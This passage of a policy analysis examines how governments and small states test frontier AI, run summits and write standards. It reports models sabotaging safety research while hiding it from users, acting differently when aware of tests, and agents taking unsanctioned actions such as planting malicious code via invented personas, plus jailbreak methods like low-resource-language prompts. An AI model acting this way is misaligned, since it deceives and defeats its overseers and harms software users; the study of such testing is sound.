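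Once a closed model is on sale, a government can test it through an ordinary paid account, but the safeguards stay on. If the model refuses to write malware, the testers still don't know whether it could. Testers can do more with an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own machines and try to train the refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026 without needing DeepSeek's permission.

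A government can also test a finished application, such as the Abu Dhabi bank's chatbot with the bank's own instructions, documents and filters. It needs the bank's cooperation to do this, not the developer's.

| | Before release | Through public access | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The developer | Nobody, within the terms of the account or licence | The organisation that runs it |
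| What testers can measure | The model's full abilities and the strength of its safeguards | What ordinary users can get from it, and more if the weights are public | How well it works in one local setting |
| Who usually sees the results | The developer and the government, with a summary for the public | Whoever the government chooses | The organisation, and perhaps its regulator |
| What can follow | The developer can fix faults before launch | The government can warn buyers | The organisation can change the filters or the model |

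### What the British institute measures

UK AISI first tested frontier models in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of its work concerns hacking. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. The builders deliberately left a weak path into the earlier ranges but not into the hardest one, Zero Energy, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

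Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all twelve runs, and that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford. But the institute and a security firm, SpecterOps, spent five months designing, building and securing the range. They also tested an unreleased version of the model with its cyber safeguards off. A small country would find it much harder to get the specialists and that kind of access than to pay for the runs.

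The institute also tests how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, it examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and OpenAI summarised the results in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. The testers found no confirmed sabotage when the model started a task from scratch. When they gave it a partly finished task in which sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1 percent of cases. In 76 percent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. A tester with an ordinary account would not have seen that reasoning.

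These results need some caution, because the model sometimes showed that it knew it was in a test, and it may behave differently when it thinks it isn't. Testers also have little time. The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking tests only from 10 to 13 November, and Schwab and colleagues report that independent evaluators also get days rather than weeks, and inconsistent access.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The findings didn't stop the release, but they supported OpenAI's earlier judgement that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once. That advice is useful to a British hospital, for example, even if OpenAI changes nothing.

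### Fixes that developers made

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the best record of a developer acting on the institute's findings. CAISI is the American government's testing centre. From May to August 2025, the British testers tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

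The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. They attacked repeatedly as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities had let people put harmful material into the system, or get it out, without triggering moderation. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by fixing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining the classifiers that detect harmful content.

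By the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked.

Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its jailbreak defences before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the architecture of those defences and improved the filters in response to the institutes' findings.

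These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI does not say which reports led to which fixes. It gives more detail about the American centre, which found a way to take over the computer systems that ChatGPT Agent could use in a session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Even so, the British case is stronger evidence of influence than anything the EU's market rules have yet produced. A government without a frontier developer of its own found faults, and the developer fixed them in products it sells around the world, so a user in Lima has the same improved safeguards as one in London. But the fixes took less work than retraining a model, and OpenAI wanted them. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a test suggested delaying a profitable release.

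### When access fails or a test goes wrong

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Only selected American organisations could then use the model. The public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows, so public access to Fable could not have replaced the missing test.

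Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic refused. The institute had tested its previous model, Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. Access later resumed, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But the British government had no way to require access to one important model when Anthropic refused it.

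A few weeks before the refusal, the institute had published awkward findings about Mythos 5. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's 122 hacking tests that summer, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5, according to Ticong. The other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also names. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer rejected the code.

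UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

For GPT-6 Astra, the institute used a safer method, in which another AI model simulated everything outside the agent. The agent could attack a software project that did not exist. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A new institute elsewhere would be wise to start with simulations like these, because if Britain's well-funded testers lost control of an agent, a team of ten could easily do the same.

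### Institutes in six other countries

Other governments have set up institutes with less money and usually less access. The budget and staffing figures in the table come from public announcements, mostly made when the institutes launched, and cover different periods and kinds of work.

| Country | Money or staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$50 million from 2022 for the university centre that became the institute | Joint tests with other institutes |
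| Japan | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to reach about 200 | Joint tests, and a 2025 cooperation agreement with Anthropic |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Joint tests |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Joint tests |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Joint tests, and a 2026 agreement to share research with UK AISI |
| India | A network of universities and other partners | No part in the joint tests on languages and agents |

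Canada's sum is worth about 34 million euros, less than a third of what Britain had set aside for its institute by the end of 2024, and it also has to fund academic research. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs the academic programmes and another does government-directed research. Canada's national research council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, so some of the country's capacity to do this is still new.

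Singapore makes up for its size partly by publishing methods that others can use. Its 2023 AI strategy also promises that the government will test frontier models itself. OpenAI has published an account of its work with the British institute, but no developer has published a comparable account of fixes made for any of these six institutes.

### Joint tests across languages

Small institutes can do more by sharing the work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also describes a shift in its mandate towards the science of measurement.

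In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores noticeably. If two institutes word the instructions differently, one may rate the same model as safer than the other does.

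Singapore, Japan and the UK then led an exercise to find out whether test results change with the language. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) is the full report. The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, so they needed no special access. They ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

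The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them. The safeguards were stronger in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which matters because a government with few Telugu speakers on its staff would be tempted to rely on it.

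Split evenly across ten languages and five types of harm, 6,000 prompts come to 120 for each combination. If a model failed on 12 of 120 English prompts for one type of harm and 18 of 120 in Kiswahili, it would have 50% more failures in Kiswahili, but chance alone could easily produce that gap. The exercise was better suited to finding problems in the method than to ranking languages by safety.

In July 2025 the network reported on a test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and the British institute led on cybersecurity. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because the final answer may look harmless. An agent that books the right hotel may have sent the customer's passport number to the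 wrong website along the way, so testers have to read every step. The participants again concentrated on the method. Singapore AISI hopes the exercise will lead to a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages.

### Do local testers find what developers miss?

There is good evidence that outside testers can find flaws a developer has missed. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79 percent of the requests, compared with under 1 percent in English. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before release, but the model's safety training had carried over poorly to these languages.

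Local knowledge matters as well as language. A translator in California may put a question about marriage into perfect Tamil without knowing which surnames reveal a person's caste. In late 2024, Singapore's government invited people from nine Asian countries to try to elicit cultural stereotypes from four models. More of the successful attempts were in regional languages than in English.

Frontier models have become much better in smaller languages since then, and developers can pay for multilingual testing themselves. The joint exercises also used models behind the frontier, and nobody has yet published a case of a developer fixing a frontier model because of a joint exercise. To produce such a case, a network could privately give a developer the prompts its model failed on, then run them again on the next version. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in much the same way on biological misuse, but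 they met weekly and OpenAI wanted the results.

### AI Verify and tests of finished applications

Singapore has done more than most countries to test AI applications. Its AI Verify toolkit, which dates from 2022, also checks how a company manages an AI system. The government added a toolkit for language models in 2024. According to Schwab and colleagues, AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks.

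In February 2025 the government and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that it set up, began a pilot to test generative AI applications already in use or close to it. They matched 17 organisations running such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that general benchmarks were often a poor fit. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to summarise patients' records. A standard safety benchmark may show that the underlying model won't give bomb-making instructions, but the hospital needs to know how often a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. Testing for that requires somebody to collect realistic records and decide how many omissions are too many.

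The testers also learned to check each step inside the application, because testers who see only the final output may blame the model for errors made elsewhere. For example, if the hospital's tool fetches the wrong patient's record, its summary will be wrong even if the model works perfectly. Testers who find this error can tell the hospital to repair the search, which it can do without the developer.

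In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme. It remains voluntary, so careful companies are more likely to join than careless ones, and a company with a bad result may keep it private. The government has proposed a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. Until it adopts such measures, AI Verify will mainly help hospitals that already want to find faults.

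### Tests without the power to act on them

Weak legal authority is normal for this kind of work. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six of these provisions are in binding law. Ninety allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and thirty allow an independent third party to do it, with some offering both options. Another 23 create institutes, toolkits or programmes without requiring anyone to be tested.

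Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, under the EU's legal duties for large models. No national safety institute in the sample can make a developer change a model. The British institute, UK AISI, hopes to contribute to best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to set requirements itself, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

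There is a reasonable argument for keeping testing voluntary. OpenAI showed British testers unfinished safeguards and let them attack these freely, and its lawyers might have objected if the same people could fine the company. An institute with legal powers might see more documents but fewer prototypes. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when a model is most worrying, as the Mythos 5.1 case shows.

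A government could give the institute few powers and rely on those of other bodies, so that the institute never had to threaten anyone. If a central bank told banks not to let any model make lending decisions until the national institute had tested it, a developer could still refuse the test, but it would lose the banks as customers. This would work best for common commercial uses, since a developer that keeps a dangerous model away from the public has no such customers to lose.

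### Australia's choice

Australia had to decide what its institute should do with a small budget. One view is that it should concentrate on national security, which means hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The potential harm is greatest there, and developers have a reason to cooperate with governments that have information about attackers that companies lack. A broader view is that the institute should also deal with scams, discrimination and harm to children. Australians are more likely to face these problems, and existing regulators need technical help with them.

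Voluntary access has already produced results, including OpenAI's repairs, although sceptics could argue for spending the money elsewhere because either kind of institute would depend on developers' goodwill. The repairs also support the case for the narrow remit, because they concerned biological misuse.

But Australia would gain little by repeating British tests with a fraction of the staff. Under a May 2026 agreement, UK AISI and the Australian institute share research findings and work together on best practice. Australia could rely on this cooperation for much of the security work, keep a few specialists who can judge the British results, and spend more on testing local applications, which requires no developer's permission. The risk is that the most important British findings concern unreleased models, and a developer that gives UK AISI access to one may not want it to share those findings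 with Australia.

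## Summits and shared scientific assessments

An institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but a government can call an AI summit whenever it likes, as long as enough important participants want to come. Switzerland will host the next large summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost at almost 6 million francs, roughly a seventh of what the EU had set aside for its AI Office by late 2024.

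### What a host controls

A summit's host chooses its subject. For the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, the Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists these as spreading the benefits of AI and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Sponsors may contribute money but may not influence the agenda or the political results. Switzerland also wants to press for wider participation, including by developing countries, and for closer links between rule-making and science, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

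The host also decides whom to invite and usually writes the first draft of the closing statement. A sentence in that draft tends to stay unless somebody objects, but a government that wants to add a sentence has to persuade everyone else. After the summit, the host can set a deadline for the guests' commitments and ask the next host to check whether they were met.

Suppose the Swiss draft asks developers to tell a national safety institute whenever an AI agent escapes from a test. Ministers accept the wording, and six developers sign because none wants to be the only one missing. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028 according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), publishes a list of who has complied. A legislator drafting a bill then copies the Swiss wording. By then, reporting escapes has become a norm, although no government had the power to impose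 it. But a powerful participant could have weakened the wording before anyone signed, or the next host could have dropped the subject.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | What the host wanted | What came out of it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | Shared concern about frontier AI, with China in the room | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, and a plan for a scientific report | None of the countries attending |
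| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A declaration, promises from 16 companies, and a plan by 27 countries and the EU to work on risk thresholds | China |
| Paris, France, February 2025 | Investment and wider use of AI | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and very large investment pledges | The United States and the UK |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | Useful AI for developing countries | A declaration by more than 80 countries, and company promises on usage data and testing in more languages | Neither the United States nor China |

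Britain got the United States and China to agree at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no duties, and few countries were invited. Six months later Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where China did not sign that summit's declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China did sign the one in Paris.

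France shifted the summit series from safety towards innovation. President Macron declared "a time for innovation and acceleration", and US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (Fuelle and Lang, 2025, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*). Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign the French text, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. A host can therefore take a summit series in a direction its founder will not support.

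Fuelle and Lang hoped that governments would use the New Delhi summit to advance AI testing. India regained the support of the United States and kept that of China, but with a declaration that relied on voluntary measures. The companies' promise to strengthen testing in more languages is closer to what Fuelle and Lang wanted. It also suits India, which has 22 official languages, and a host with other priorities might not have asked for it.

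### The Seoul promises as a test case

Company promises are easier to check than declarations. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among the signatories the large American developers and companies from price-taker states, such as South Korea's Naver and Samsung and the UAE's G42.

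Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level, according to the law firm Freshfields. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

Twelve of the 20 companies met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks, though xAI had only a draft. Of the other eight, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies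 without a proper framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had failed to meet some part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta and xAI among them, though both had published a document.

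*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not only a result of holding a young industry to a demanding standard. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

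In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and its reviewers mostly share that concern, so their grades warrant some caution. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach only if they publish their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

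If both counts are right, eight of the 20 companies had no framework in late 2025 and another four have since retreated from the promise to stop. The other eight may have kept their promises, but nobody knows how many did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. By then, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. The British and Korean hosts had set a deadline but appointed nobody to check whether companies met it, so non-profits did most of the checking.

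### Law or competition?

Law is a poor explanation for the rush to publish. More than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR had already counted 12 by that March, so most came out within a few weeks of the Paris deadline. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 were still months away. Companies knew the AI Act would soon impose duties on them, but this does not explain why so many published in February.

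The summit deadline and competition for a good reputation explain the timing better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, and a company that signed alongside them would have looked careless without one. Because those three frameworks came before the summit, the hosts can take credit for at most nine of the 12.

Competition also explains much of the retreat. A developer that stops at a danger threshold may lose customers to one that continues. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors'. If two developers each allow themselves to match whatever the other has already released, both can take more and more risk without breaking their frameworks.

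Law now does more to keep the frameworks in existence. Mistral ignored the Seoul deadline but later signed the EU's Code, whose signatories must give the AI Office a framework for any model that poses a systemic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks but also to promise very little in them.

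Seoul is still the best example of a summit helping to spread a norm. The hosts persuaded 17 more companies to promise to publish safety frameworks, as three already did, and the EU and California later wrote the practice into their own rules. EU and California officials could have copied Anthropic without the summit, so it is uncertain how much the summit contributed.

### Agreeing on the science first

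At Bletchley, governments also backed a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition shortly before Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shortly before New Delhi. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the latest edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

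Governments can nominate experts and comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The writers do not recommend policies, so a minister who would never sign a limit on AI agents can still accept a description of how agents fail. Negotiators who agree on the facts may later find it easier to agree on a rule. A regulator in Lima with no testers of its own can also use the report to judge a developer's claims.

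This method does not avoid politics entirely. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. The report's influence is also hard to trace beyond other documents, and there is no published example of a developer changing a model because of it. The scientists who met in Singapore took their definition of general-purpose AI from the report. The November 2025 update gave policymakers a record of promises that companies had kept poorly, doing best on labelling AI-made content and worst on protecting their models' weights.

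### Singapore's meetings of scientists

In April 2025, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo said her country was gathering the world's AI safety researchers, despite having no frontier models, because it could choose to "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). The conference's planning committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

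The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that reflects the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article published by the OECD. The priorities cover how to assess the risks of an AI system, how to build a trustworthy one, and how to control it after release.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, and went through several revisions after comments from the steering committee and the participants. The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the EU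 took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from a US government body.

Everyone contributed as an individual, so Alibaba is not committed to anything because one of its employees took part in Singapore. This probably makes it easier for Chinese and American researchers to attend, but it also means the document creates no promise that anyone could check.

The second edition adds a fourth area of research, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This area covers how societies can monitor AI, prepare for failures and respond to them. Much of this work suits a price-taker state because it doesn't depend on what foreign developers do. For example, a hospital in Singapore can practise working without its AI system, and a bank can patch its software faster.

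A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent has access only to what it needs for its task, so a travel agency's booking assistant should not be able to read the payroll. For each principle, the report describes the rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and techniques that companies already use. A regulator can therefore borrow a method without having to establish that it is feasible. But in this case, it is mostly developers who influence the report, rather than the reverse.

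The only sign that funders are following the Consensus's priorities comes from Singapore, its host. In May 2026 Teo said Singapore was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects the Consensus had prioritised (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She did not say who had made the offers or how much they were worth. No laboratory has publicly reported moving money or staff because of the Consensus.

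Agreement among these scientists is weaker evidence of the wider field's views than their number suggests, because people who worry about AI safety are more likely to attend such a meeting. Max Tegmark, for instance, chairs the Future of Life Institute and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that better research will not be enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

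### When hosts preferred investment

In June 2025, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI in Canada that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, contrasts it with the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process, which had produced a code of conduct for developers. The 2025 statement dealt mainly with growth, energy and helping small companies adopt AI. Counting a word is a crude test of what a statement covers, but Kraus found that this one also left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats.

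Kraus blames the Trump administration for much of the change, since other leaders had reason to avoid annoying it. But France had already shifted in late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. About 18 months earlier, it had proposed that the Act cover those models. In between, ChatGPT was released and the French company Mistral raised 105 million euros. A price-taker state that hopes to have its own frontier developer may lose interest in rules for developers.

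This is a serious problem for any country that wants to spread norms through summits, because each new host can undo the work of the last. The scientific work has been more durable. Kraus lists the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among the efforts that continued, though he calls such examples "increasingly the exception". New editions of both have since appeared. The International AI Safety Report has its own chair and writers, who could carry on when France and India chose other themes for their summits. Singapore could work on the Consensus without waiting for its turn to host a summit.

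The report's continued publication is a modest success, however. While scientists were updating their findings, the companies with the most capable models were weakening their promises to pause. A government that learns about a danger from the report still needs another way to make a developer act on it.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Safety returned to the agenda after the incidents of summer 2026. That September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted common principles and standards to secure transparency and access (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026), and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). Leicht and Chatham House (*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, 2026)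 both expect international agreements to follow crises, but nobody knows whether these incidents were serious enough to prompt one.

On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Burnham urged countries to support the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Incident reporting and independent checks would fill gaps in most national rules, provided the G20 also specifies who should receive the reports and how soon.

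The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico article, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government has also struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

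Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting may avoid a quarrel with Washington, but it also means Britain will ask other countries to support independent checks that it does not yet require of Google DeepMind in London. A domestic law would make the request more convincing and would still apply if the G20 talks failed.

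If a government refuses to sign, Britain could still invite that country's companies to sign. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments even though China did not sign the declaration. But Zhipu then missed the deadline for its safety framework and faced no obvious consequences, so Britain should name somebody to check the promises before it asks for signatures.

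## Technical standards, treaties and military AI

Standards and treaties usually last longer than summit promises, which can fade when the next host picks another subject. Small states also have formal rights in many of the bodies that write standards and treaties. A government or its national standards body proposes a subject and often supplies a first draft. A committee decides whether to take it on, experts or diplomats rewrite the draft, and the members adopt it by vote or consensus. The last step, often the hardest, is getting the result used, for example by having a ministry cite the standard in its contracts or a parliament ratify the treaty.

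| Text | Who pushed for it | How it takes effect | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard on testing generative AI | Singapore | National standards bodies vote, and buyers or laws then cite it | Early drafting |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Japan | Companies choose to report | In use |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | Singapore and its neighbours | Companies choose to follow it | In use |
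| Council of Europe convention on AI | The Council's members | Five ratifications | One ratification |
| A Coruña text on military AI | Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea | States endorse it, without legal duties | 45 endorsements |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | Austria | The General Assembly votes, without legal duties | Talks, but no treaty |

### Singapore's standard for testing generative AI

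The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, SC 42. Each participating national standards body has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's. Members have three months to vote on a proposed standard. According to ISO, a simple majority of the participating members must approve it, which means 19 votes in a committee of 36, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts.

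Countries have less equal influence once drafting starts. The experts in the working group act as independent specialists rather than national delegates, and they revise the text until they agree. A large developer can pay several employees to follow one standard for years, while a small country may have only one suitable official, who also has many other duties.

Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, passed its first vote, which closed on 10 June 2025 (Serbia's ISS, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*). The project began that September (Germany's DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Singapore publicised it in April 2026, when it hosted an SC 42 meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls ISO/IEC 42119-8 the first international standard of its kind.

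The standard was further from completion than the announcement suggests. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered the project in its work programme. In July DIN still listed it as an approved work item. The working group has a draft, but the committee has not yet agreed on one. The finished document will be a Technical Specification, which ISO uses where methods are still developing and which needs fewer votes than a full International Standard.

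The draft builds on Singapore's testing tools, including AI Verify. It covers systems that take and return text, such as chatbots and tools that write code. It deals with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to make a system misbehave. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal, excludes attacks that corrupt a model's training data and says the standard will not set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts.

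Suppose a bank's chatbot leaks a customer's details in response to one hostile prompt in 200. A laboratory that tries 50 prompts has a 78 percent chance of seeing no leak, while one that tries 5,000 should see about 25 leaks. Both could truthfully claim to have followed the standard. But the standard would include guidance on documentation, so a buyer who read both reports could probably see why their results differed. Government buyers in Tokyo and Sydney could cite the same method but would still have to choose their own pass marks.

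According to the proposal, model developers increasingly want common methods. That makes the standard easier to adopt than a rule they oppose, but also weaker evidence that Singapore can make them do something they don't want to do.

### The Hiroshima Process and its reports

Japan used its G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions. At a meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, they committed to monitoring how companies applied the code. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire, piloted it with 20 organisations in ten countries, and launched it in February 2025. By then, 21 months had passed since the process began, and the G7 presidency had changed twice.

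*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Most of the reports came from price-taker states, though many of the organisations there use or adapt models instead of training them at the frontier. The OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, told a panel in New Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports by February 2026 (Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

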